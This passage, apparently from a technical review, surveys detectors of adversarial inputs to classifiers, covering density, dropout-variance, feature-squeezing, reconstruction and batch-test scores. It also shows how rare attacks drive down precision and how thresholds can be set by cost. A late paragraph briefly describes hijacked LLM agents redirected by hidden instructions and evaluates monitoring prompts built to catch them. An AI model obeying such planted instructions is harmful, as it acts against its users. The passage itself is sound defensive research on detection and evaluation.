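Many layers output only zero or positive numbers, so Miller and colleagues take logarithms before fitting a mixture of bell curves. Their preferred version models features in pairs, because a few unusual features can go unnoticed in a joint model of hundreds. A layer with 400 features has 79,800 pairs, each with its own density model, and the detector gives more weight to pairs with strong connections to the next layer.

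Noise affects the comparison less than it affects density alone. Miller and colleagues fitted both kinds of detector to noise-free MNIST digits, then added noisy digits to the clean test examples. Against the fast gradient sign method, the AUC of Feinman and colleagues' density score fell from 0.97 to 0.78, while the AUC of a basic version of the comparison fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. A noisy digit lies in a sparse region, but its features still agree with its label.

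Because of the rescaling, an input can be very improbable under both classes and still score low if the ratio of the two densities matches the classifier's output. The method therefore suits small changes to ordinary images better than inputs that resemble no class.

#### Which layer to use

*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) found that attacks were harder to detect in layers closer to the output. By that stage, an attacked image of a cat that the network classifies as a dog has features close to those of clean dog images. Earlier layers keep more evidence of the cat, but their features are harder to model.

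The best layer to monitor depends on the attack. When Craighero and colleagues scored each layer separately, the middle layers were best against the fast gradient sign method, while the last layer was best against the basic iterative method. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best layer changed with the dataset. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore has to monitor several layers and decide how to weight them.

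### Instability of the prediction

Other detectors perturb the classifier or the input and use the amount the output changes as the score. They can detect adversarial inputs even when the features look normal, provided that the wrong label changes easily under perturbation.

Feinman and colleagues disturb the classifier with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units. Engineers normally use dropout during training to prevent overfitting. Here the detector leaves it on, runs the same input 50 times and computes the variance of the outputs:

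$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\hat y_i\|^2-\left\|\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right\|^2,$$

where ŷ_i is the list of class probabilities from run i and T is the number of runs. If a two-class network always outputs 0.9 and 0.1, U is zero. If the two numbers swap places in half of the runs, U is 0.32. The detector needs no separate model of clean data, although the defender still has to see typical values on clean inputs to set a threshold. It will tend to flag clean inputs that are ambiguous, such as a 4 that looks rather like a 9.

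An attack can also make the output more stable. When Feinman and colleagues ran the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 well past the point where the label changed, only 4% of the resulting images had a higher dropout variance than their originals, while 99% had a lower density. A detector that flagged high variance would therefore have got most comparisons backwards. When the attack stopped at the first wrong label, the variance rose for 83% of images and the density fell for 76%. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined the two scores, which gave an overall AUC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, even though the clean test images included some with random noise of the same average size as the attacks' changes.

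Instead of disturbing the network, a detector can add noise to the input, as in *The Odds are Odd*, or simplify it. The second approach goes by the name of feature squeezing. The detector might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels or smooth the image, and then compare the class probabilities p before and after the simplification s:

$$S(x)=\|p(x)-p(s(x))\|_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences. If the probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4. The idea is that rounding or smoothing destroys a faint computed pattern but leaves the visible object intact. Clean images fail the test when the fine detail carries the meaning, as with small print or a distant object a few pixels wide.

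A cruder version compares only the labels and raises an alarm when they differ. Miller and colleagues tried this with blurred images and found that their own detector performed better. Comparing only labels misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same, such as a fall from 99% to 55%.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods model the input itself. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. After training on clean data alone, it should rebuild clean inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. With E for the compressing half and R for the rebuilding half, the anomaly score is

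$$S(x)=\|x-R(E(x))\|^2 .$$

MagNet, one of the defences that Crecchi and colleagues review, uses autoencoders trained to remove noise. It rejects an input if its reconstruction error is large, and otherwise passes the reconstructed version to the classifier in the hope that reconstruction has removed the attack. Miller and colleagues object that MagNet needed settings that differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10 and are hard to choose without examples of attacks, and that it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

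Small adversarial changes are hard to detect from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an autoencoder rebuilds clean images with an error of about 0.05 per number, the total squared error is about 7.7. An attack that shifts every number by 0.01 adds only about 0.3, even if the autoencoder removes the attack completely. The error could easily vary by more than that between ordinary photographs. Clean images with intricate textures also have high error because they are hard to compress.

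A detector can use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to compute an anomaly score in two ways. The GAN's generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial image, and its discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. The two are trained against each other until the artificial images become hard to distinguish from real ones. The detector can then search for the z whose image is closest to the input x and use the remaining error as the score, or it can treat a low D(x) as a sign of an anomaly. Researchers first used these scores to find visible abnormalities in medical scans. Wang and colleagues found them weak against evasion attacks, because a small change to the input often changes neither score much.

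Their remedy was to make the GAN depend on the label. The detector passes the classifier's answer ĉ to the generator and computes

$$S_g=\min_z\|x-G(z\,|\,\hat c)\|^2 .$$

If an attacker has made the classifier read a 6 as a 7, the generator can produce only sevens, so even its closest match to the image has a large error. The discriminator also outputs a probability for each class, and a low probability for the predicted class ĉ raises the score further. As in Miller and colleagues' method, the detector compares the input with the label instead of looking for a visible flaw in the image.

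Clean images that the classifier mislabels cause trouble because they create the same mismatch as an attack. Mode collapse, in which the generator learns to produce only some varieties of a class, is another risk because clean images of the missing varieties then have no good match. Wang and colleagues warn that collapse becomes more likely as the number of classes grows, although their detector still outperformed earlier ones in their tests.

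### Scores for sensor data

Sensor readings arrive in sequence, so detectors often treat a window of readings as one point. For example, an hour of glucose levels taken every five minutes becomes a list of twelve numbers.

The k-nearest-neighbours score is the average distance from the new point to the k closest clean points. For single readings with k = 3, a reading of 250 whose closest clean values are 180, 190 and 200 scores 60, while a reading of 100 whose closest are 98, 99 and 101 scores about 1.3. The method needs no training beyond storing the clean data, but if a patient's stored records include few high readings, every real spike would look like an attack.

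Deep k-nearest neighbours compares an input's features at each layer of the classifier with those of the training examples, and checks the labels of the closest ones. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the neighbours are mostly cats, the prediction lacks support and the detector rejects the input.

A one-class support vector machine replaces the full store of clean data with a boundary around most of it. In the common version with a bell-shaped kernel, the score is

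$$S(x)=\rho-\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\!\big(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2\big),$$

where the x_i are the training points that determine the boundary, called support vectors, and training sets the weights α_i and the offset ρ. Points with a positive score lie outside. The defender chooses γ, which controls how closely the boundary follows the data, and a second setting, ν, which controls the share of training points that may fall outside. At ν = 0.05, the method can leave out up to 5% of the clean training data by design, and these will often be the rare but real states of a patient or machine.

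The scale of the features matters here for the same reason as in the Mahalanobis example. When Craighero and colleagues rescaled a network's features to have equal variance in every direction before fitting this method, the AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.83 to 0.90. This is consistent with a conjecture they cite, that much of the Mahalanobis score's success comes from directions in which clean data hardly vary.

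Comparing each input with thousands of stored examples is slow, especially when the detector does this at several layers. Crecchi and colleagues replace the support vectors with a fixed number of reference points whose positions the detector learns. This cut the number of comparisons by a factor of up to 73 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10 without reducing classification accuracy.

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, learns the features and the boundary together. It trains a network g to map clean data as close as possible to a fixed centre c, and the score is

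$$S(x)=\|g(x)-c\|^2 .$$

The network could minimise its training loss by mapping every input to the centre, which would make the scores useless, so designers restrict its structure to rule this out. The method tends to flag legitimate patterns that were rare in the training data, because training did little to move them towards the centre.

Two further methods treat the order of the readings explicitly. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. An LSTM autoencoder compresses a whole window and rebuilds it, and the score is the squared error summed over the steps:

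$$S(x)=\sum_t\|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2 .$$

An error-based detector can catch a forged jump from 100 to 250 even if each value is common on its own. A real jump, such as one after a faulty sensor comes back online, also raises the error.

MAD-GAN trains a GAN, with LSTMs as both generator and discriminator, on windows that each cover several sensors. Its score is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and a discriminator term that grows as the window looks less real. Because the GAN models the sensors jointly, a heart rate and a glucose level that are each normal can still score high as a pair. For the same reason, it is sensitive to a patient whose readings combine in an unusual way.

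### Detectors trained on known attacks

All the scores so far can work with clean data alone. A supervised detector also uses adversarial inputs that the defender has generated. The simplest version feeds one or more scores s into a logistic regression, which outputs an estimated probability of attack:

$$p(\text{attack}\,|\,s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\beta_0+\beta^\top s)\big)} .$$

Training chooses the weights β that best separate the clean examples from the attacked ones. More complex versions attach a small neural network to one of the classifier's layers and train it for the same task. These detectors can be very accurate on the attacks in their training data, but they learn only where those attacks differ from clean data, and another attack may differ elsewhere.

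Craighero and colleagues tested this by fitting detectors to the fast gradient sign method and running them against other attacks. The table gives AUCs for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Score | Fitted on the same attack | Fitted on the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.96 |
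| All three combined | 0.99 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, which is surprising because the two attacks are closely related. A likely reason is that the attacks show up in different layers and the regression had learned to rely on the wrong ones. The combined detector also performed worse, even though two of its three components still worked. Craighero and colleagues describe the combination as robust to unknown attacks because it or the one-class method had the best AUC in almost all settings, but that description is too generous given this row.

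The distinction between supervised and unsupervised detectors is not always clear. Lee and colleagues fit a model to clean data and then use attacked examples to choose the layer weights, though they report that examples from the fast gradient sign method suffice for detecting other attacks. Feinman and colleagues use four attacks to combine their two scores. Miller and colleagues argue that a detector is supervised if its settings depend on examples of an attack, because the attack is no longer unknown. Their method and that of Wang and colleagues do not use such examples.

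### Geometric scores in vision-language models

Recent work applies the older formulas to vision-language models, which map images and text to points in a shared space, called embeddings. To classify an image, such a model compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) score each image against a batch of randomly chosen clean images, using 128 for the vision-language model CLIP. They test four scores separately: the average distance to the 10 nearest embeddings, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), kernel density and Mahalanobis distance. Their Mahalanobis score uses a single mean and covariance for all clean images, whereas Lee and colleagues used a separate mean for each class. LID uses several layers, while the other three scores use only the image encoder's output.

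The argument for distance is based on how these embeddings vary, which is a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that attacks push images into the directions in which clean data vary little. They also prove that an attack increases an embedding's expected distance from a random clean one. The proof assumes that the attacked embedding lies more than three times as far from the surface formed by clean data as any clean embedding does, so it covers only attacks that move the embedding a long way.

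On one version of CLIP, all four scores had AUCs above 0.96 on five image datasets. The results varied much more on ALBEF and TCL, models that merge image and text in additional layers. When an attack targeted the merged representation in TCL, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.33 on a picture-and-caption dataset. Attacked images were usually closer to their neighbours than clean ones were, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. LID, whose inputs included the merged layers, reached 0.85. The attack probably had little detectable effect on the part of the model used to compute the nearest-neighbour score.

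The reference batch can cause false alarms because its 128 images leave out at least 872 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A clean photograph's neighbours will often all be images of other things, and it could score high only because its subject is unlike anything in the batch. GeoDetect also needs attacked examples to set its thresholds, so a threshold that suits one attack may not suit another.

### Testing a batch of inputs

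*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a window of recent inputs together instead of scoring each input separately. The window may mix clean and attacked inputs, and the test checks whether the window as a whole comes from the same distribution as a clean reference set. This is a two-sample test like the one that failed for Carlini and Wagner. Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual measure mainly compares the average positions of the two sets, and they add two measures of how the data vary.

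The first is the variance discrepancy, which compares how widely the features spread. The system measures the similarity ℓ of every pair of inputs in a set Z, on a scale where identical features score 1 and distant ones approach 0. The spread is one minus the average similarity:

$$V(Z)=1-\frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell\big(f(z_i),f(z_j)\big),\qquad \mathrm{VD}=\big(V(X)-V(Y)\big)^2,$$

where X is the reference set and Y the window. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.4 in the window, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6 and the discrepancy is 0.04. Because of the square, a window counts as unusual whether it is too scattered or too uniform.

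The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy uses the instability idea. For every input, the system makes several noisy copies and calculates the covariance matrix of their features, which records how strongly and in which directions they move. It then compares the matrices from the two sets:

$$\mathrm{PCD}=\bar\rho_{XX}+\bar\rho_{YY}-2\bar\rho_{XY}.$$

ρ̄_XX is the average similarity between the matrices of two different reference inputs, ρ̄_YY is the same average for two different inputs in the window, and ρ̄_XY is the average for pairs with one input from each set. If clean and incoming inputs respond to noise in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

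USAD puts the two numbers in a list T and combines them as

$$T^\top\,\Sigma_A^{-1}\,T,$$

where Σ_A is their covariance over many pairs of clean batches. This is the same arithmetic as in the Mahalanobis distance. A measure that hardly moves on clean data counts for more, and two measures that rise and fall together don't count twice.

USAD sets its threshold as Carlini and Wagner's test does, by pooling the two sets and splitting them again at random. With 999 random splits and a 5% limit on false alarms, it flags the window if at most 49 splits give a value as large as the original split did. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, as long as clean inputs follow the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts can break this condition. For example, if somebody uploads ten photographs of the same dog, the window will be far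 more uniform than a varied reference set.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every window of ten attacked images, whereas an earlier test based on average positions flagged 29%. When clean images were mixed in, so that only 10 of 50 images were attacked, USAD flagged 35% of the windows. The variance discrepancy, one of the two measures USAD combines, flagged 78% on its own. Combining two measures can therefore weaken a test when one of them provides most of the signal.

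A test on a batch can show that recent traffic no longer looks clean, but not which inputs an attacker has changed. If the system rejects a window of 50 images that contains 10 attacked ones, it also rejects 40 clean ones, and the test may miss a single attack in a window. A 5% false-alarm rate for windows is also not comparable with a 5% false-positive rate for individual inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the test as a monitor that triggers closer inspection, perhaps by a detector that scores each input. They show how to rank the inputs in a flagged window by how much each contributes to the two measures, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the window.

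## Why higher recall lowers precision

When a defender lowers the threshold to catch more attacks, false alarms usually increase faster than detected attacks. The third premise requires a threshold that gives acceptable recall and precision. Whether one exists depends on how fast false alarms increase and how rare attacks are.

### The precision formula

Suppose N inputs arrive, and write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then πN inputs are adversarial and the detector flags πrN of them. The other (1−π)N inputs are clean and the detector flags (1−π)fN of them. Precision is the adversarial share of everything flagged, so N cancels:

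$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\dfrac{f}{r}} .$$

The second form shows that at a fixed base rate, precision depends only on r/f, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an adversarial input than a clean one. If this ratio is 1, the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random, and its precision equals the base rate.

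Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 on clean inputs and one with mean 3 on adversarial inputs, both with variance 1. The AUC is about 0.98, which would look strong in most papers. The table gives three thresholds the defender could choose.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | r/f | Precision, half of inputs attacked | Precision, one attack per 1,000 inputs |
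|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 75% | 1.0% | 75 | 98.7% | 7.0% |
| 1.36 | 95% | 8.8% | 10.8 | 91.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.67 | 99% | 25% | 4.0 | 79.8% | 0.4% |

When half of the inputs are attacks, the defender can raise recall from 75% to 95% and lose only seven percentage points of precision. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, precision is poor at all three thresholds.

Each time the threshold is lowered, the detector raises more false alarms for each extra attack it catches. A million inputs at the lower base rate include 1,000 attacks. The highest threshold catches 750 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Moving to the middle threshold catches 200 more attacks and adds about 78,000 false alarms, or roughly 390 for each extra attack. Moving to the lowest threshold catches another 40 attacks and adds about 162,000 false alarms, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack.

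### Why the ratio falls, and when it doesn't

Lowering the threshold slightly from t adds the inputs that score just below t. How many of the new flags are attacks depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how common that score is among adversarial inputs and among clean ones. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. In the example it is

$$\Lambda(t)=\frac{p_{\text{adv}}(t)}{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}=e^{\,3t-4.5},$$

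which is about 12 at the highest threshold in the table, 0.65 at the middle one and 0.08 at the lowest.

The ROC curve is concave because the likelihood ratio rises with the score. It is steepest at the left, where only the highest scores count as suspicious, and flattens as the threshold drops. The ratio of recall to false positive rate, r/f, is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve, so it is the average slope of the curve up to that point. Lowering the threshold further adds a section with a slope below this average, which reduces r/f and therefore precision.

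Recall and precision can rise together if some clean inputs have the highest anomaly scores. Suppose 1% of clean inputs are genuine extremes that score above every attack. A threshold just below their scores flags only clean inputs, so precision is zero. If the defender lowers the threshold until the detector catches 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2%, both recall and precision rise. This case is realistic because clean medical data contain many such extremes. Measured precision can also fluctuate in small test sets, because a few high-scoring clean inputs change it substantially when the detector has flagged few other inputs.

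The rule also describes a single detector at different thresholds. A better score or different training data moves the whole ROC curve and can raise recall and precision together. A change in the base rate can also raise both, since precision rises during a wave of attacks even if the detector is unchanged.

### When attacks are rare

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examined how the base rate affects systems that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how many healthy people take the test.

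Axelsson then imagines a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-positive rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. When attacks are rare, a defender therefore usually gains more precision by cutting false alarms than by raising recall. Axelsson's argument would hold even if the assumed number of intrusions were fairly far off.

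Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If there are 100 clean inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who responded agreed that security papers often neglect the base rate.

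*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for deception with synthetic media. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, a defence that lets 99.9% of harmless cases through reaches 47.4% precision, which implies a recall of about 90%. More than half of its interventions would disrupt legitimate people. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because defenders rarely know the true one.

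Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect with real detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors look for a different kind of attack, in which hidden instructions redirect a language model that uses tools such as email, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector, with an AUC of 0.879, flagged 19% of harmless sessions at a threshold that caught 77% of attacks. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack caught.

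Precision also depends on the clean inputs. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", a more difficult set of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A single false-positive rate is therefore an average over a particular mixture of clean inputs, and a system that receives a larger share of unusual clean inputs than the test set will have lower precision than the formula predicts.

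Test sets seldom resemble any of these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also contained normal inputs. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. High precision on such a test is weak evidence of high precision in a system where attacks are rare.

A defender can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing which inputs to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. In the phishing study that NIST describes, for example, about 2% of the pages that the system had already marked as uncertain were adversarial. At that base rate and 75% recall, the precision of the detector in the worked example would rise from 7% to about 62%. However, attacks outside the selected group would go unchecked.

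### The 2017 retests

In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 retests, some detectors were far from a usable operating point even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The table adds the ratio r/f and the precision if one input in 1,000 is an attack. All the figures are for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Detector | Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate | r/f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
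| Trained on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.17% |
| Reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 2.9 | 0.29% |
| First stage of a cascade | MNIST | 62% | 37% | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| First stage of a cascade | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| Whole cascade | MNIST | at most 100% | 92% | at most 1.1 | at most 0.11% |
| Whole cascade | CIFAR-10 | at most 100% | 98% | at most 1.0 | at most 0.10% |

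A randomly chosen input has a 0.1% chance of being an attack at this base rate. An alarm from the best of these detectors raises the chance to 0.29%, and an alarm from the whole cascade hardly raises it.

Li and Li built the cascade by attaching a simple classifier to each of several layers of the network. The system accepted an input only if every stage accepted it. In the original tests, which used an older attack, the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images without flagging any clean ones. A cascade makes sense under those conditions, because each further stage can catch more attacks without flagging clean images. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the stages on their stronger attack, the first stage alone flagged 37% of clean MNIST images and 40% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

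If k detectors each flag a share f of clean inputs, and their false alarms are independent, the share of clean inputs that at least one of them flags is

$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

If six stages each flagged 37% of clean inputs independently, together they would flag 94%. Ten independent detectors at 1% each would flag 9.6%. False alarms usually overlap, because an unusual photograph tends to trigger several detectors. The true total is therefore often lower, but it can't be lower than the rate of the worst stage.

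Requiring detectors to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose two detectors each have 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If either can reject an input, together they have 94% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and precision at one attack per 1,000 inputs is 4.5%. If rejection requires both, recall drops to 56% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, and precision rises to 85%. The either-or rule isn't bad here, since a single detector of this quality would flag almost 9% of clean inputs to reach similar recall. The cascade failed because of the number of false alarms at every stage.

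The dropout score of Feinman and colleagues did better in the study, catching 95% of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. But Carlini and Wagner don't give a false-positive rate with either figure, so readers can't calculate precision from them.

### Measures that hide the false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all inputs, clean and adversarial, that the detector handles correctly. Carlini and Wagner object that an accuracy of 60% can describe either a very useful detector or a useless one. In a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, accuracy is

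$$\tfrac12\,(r+1-f),$$

so 60% could mean 20% recall with no false alarms, or 90% recall with 70% of clean inputs flagged. The first detector would stop one attack in five and inconvenience nobody. The second would make the system unusable.

The accuracies match even more closely in the worked example, where the highest and lowest thresholds are both 87% accurate, although the lowest produces 25 times as many false alarms. Accuracy is an even worse guide on realistic traffic. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Even with less extreme proportions, accuracy can hide a large fall in recall. In a test of Android apps by Arp and colleagues, taking the malware from the same app store as the harmless apps lowered one classifier's recall from 96% to 85%, but its accuracy only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

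AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and the part of the ROC curve below a false-positive rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A detector could therefore miss every adversarial input at false-positive rates below 1% and still have an AUC of 0.99.

AUC also does not show where the designer has put the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues ran a published monitoring prompt on two language models and got AUCs of 0.930 and 0.934. Under the prompt's own decision rule, both models caught close to 90% of attacks, but the first flagged 17% of harmless sessions and the second only 4%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 9.6% for the first model and 32% for the second.

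Carlini and Wagner therefore asked researchers to report recall and the false-positive rate together, including at least the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so that others can compare detectors. A full ROC curve would be better. The two rates must also come from the same threshold and test. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a study of what intrusion-detection papers report, makes this its main requirement, because a lower false-alarm rate can come from a better detector or from one that misses more attacks.

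A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for many systems, though it is a sensible common standard. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that rate limits precision to 9%, even if the detector catches every attack. For half of all alarms to be real, recall has to be 999 times the false-positive rate. The detector in the worked example, which has an AUC of 0.98, reaches that ratio only at a threshold of about 3.4, where it catches 35% of attacks.

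Arp and colleagues recommend using precision and recall when attacks are rare, and computing AUC only up to a tolerable false-positive rate. They also warn that precision is misleading when the test set contains too many attacks. If a paper gives both error rates at a stated threshold, readers can calculate precision for their own base rate, which is probably more useful than any precision figure from a balanced test.

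### What papers report now

Reporting has improved unevenly since 2017. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) evaluate a detector that traces how activity flows through a whole network, and they report recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside the usual measures. When they trained and tested the detector on the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, AUC was above 0.99 for all six attacks, but recall at that false-positive rate ranged from 89% to 99%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times a common limit for this dataset, which probably made them much easier to detect.

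Their test also shows how hard low false-positive rates are to measure. It used 200 clean images per attack, so a rate of 1% means two images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. For two attacks on malware classifiers, the results include a perfect AUC but zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the zero to this recall measure becoming unreliable when the scores separate almost perfectly, and advise reading it together with the other measures.

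Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, compared eight detectors for the vision-language model CLIP, using far more clean data and a stricter false-positive target. They set each threshold on 50,000 clean photographs for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and tested it on another 100,000. The table gives results against projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 3/255, and the resulting precision if there is one attack per 1,000 inputs.

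| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation of GeoDetect's LID score | 22.3% | 0.096% | 19% |
| Feature squeezing | 21.5% | 0.079% | 21% |
| TTP, which adds padding around the image | 95.6% | 0.089% | 52% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 0.027% | 79% |

These are much better operating points than those of 2017, and they show that high precision is possible even when attacks are rare. The gap between detectors is also much larger than one would expect from AUC. In GeoDetect's tests, all its scores had an AUC above 0.96 on a version of CLIP, yet the adapted score caught fewer than a quarter of attacks here. The two studies used different attacks and training data, so the strict threshold may not explain all the difference.

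Wan and Yang explain that when the target false-positive rate is 0.1%, the highest-scoring one in 1,000 clean images determines the threshold. If one of these images scores higher than an attack, no threshold can both accept the image and catch the attack. A detector can therefore separate clean from adversarial images well on average and still perform badly at this target.

VoteAlign deals with this by requiring two tests to agree. It averages three scores, then uses a separate classifier to confirm each alarm. Over ten training runs, confirmation removed 62% of the false alarms that the average score alone produced, while the number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. The second test evidently used information that the average had lost. In all these experiments the attacks targeted CLIP and not the detector, so the results don't show how recall changes when the attacker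 adapts.

#### Thresholds set on clean data

A defender can't tune a threshold to unknown attacks, so recent detectors often use one set from clean data alone. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) scores held-out clean images and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 2%, score above it. This approximately fixes the false-positive rate, but recall still depends on the attack. In Wan and Yang's experiment, TTP's recall fell from 95.6% to 59.1% at the same threshold when they switched to another gradient attack of the same size.

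The chosen false-positive rate is only approximate because another sample of clean images would give a slightly different threshold. Wan and Yang use a stricter rule, which allows at most a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds the target. With 50,000 images and a target of 0.1%, the plain method would put the threshold below the 50 highest scores, while the stricter rule leaves just under 40 above it.

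Neither method protects against a change in the clean data. Wan and Yang set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 0.5% on ImageNet photographs, then tested the detectors on other kinds of images. On EuroSAT satellite images, the adapted GeoDetect score flagged 57% of the clean inputs. Resetting its threshold on 3,000 satellite images lowered that rate to 0.2%, but recall fell from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign flagged none of the 2,000 clean test images in that experiment, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

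### Choosing a threshold by cost

The formula gives the precision at each threshold but can't say which threshold is best. That depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose that a false alarm costs C_F, a missed attack costs C_M, and correct decisions cost nothing. For an input with score s, the expected cost of flagging it is the probability that it is clean times C_F. The expected cost of accepting it is the probability that it is adversarial times C_M. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a condition on the likelihood ratio, and the detector should flag the input when

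$$\frac{p_{\text{adv}}(s)}{p_{\text{clean}}(s)}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

This is a standard result of statistical decision theory. Rare attacks and costly false alarms both raise the evidence that an alarm requires, while costly misses lower it. In the worked example, where the likelihood ratio is e^(3s−4.5), the best threshold is

$$s^*=1.5+\tfrac13\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right).$$

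With one attack per 1,000 inputs, it gives the following choices.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 98.8% | 23% | 0.4% |

Accepting a precision of 1.4% is the right choice if a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. Low precision becomes a problem when the defender doesn't have the resources to respond to each alarm.

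The response to an alarm is often easier to change than the detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* observes that more false alarms may be justified when the response is a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. A false alarm from a patient's sensor is less disruptive if the sensor takes a second reading than if it wakes the patient. Less disruptive responses let the defender lower the threshold and catch more attacks using the same anomaly score.

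The defender has to guess both the base rate and the costs. When attacks are rare, overestimating the base rate tenfold moves the threshold almost as far as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold. In the example, such an error could raise the false-positive rate from 1.2% to 6.7%. The rule also treats the base rate as fixed, but attackers can change it by attacking more or less often.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks. Acting on every signal is expensive because so few users are hackers, but ignoring them all makes the detection system pointless. The paper analyses "waiting-time" policies, which treat the response as a decision separate from the alarm.

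### A glucose sensor's false alarms

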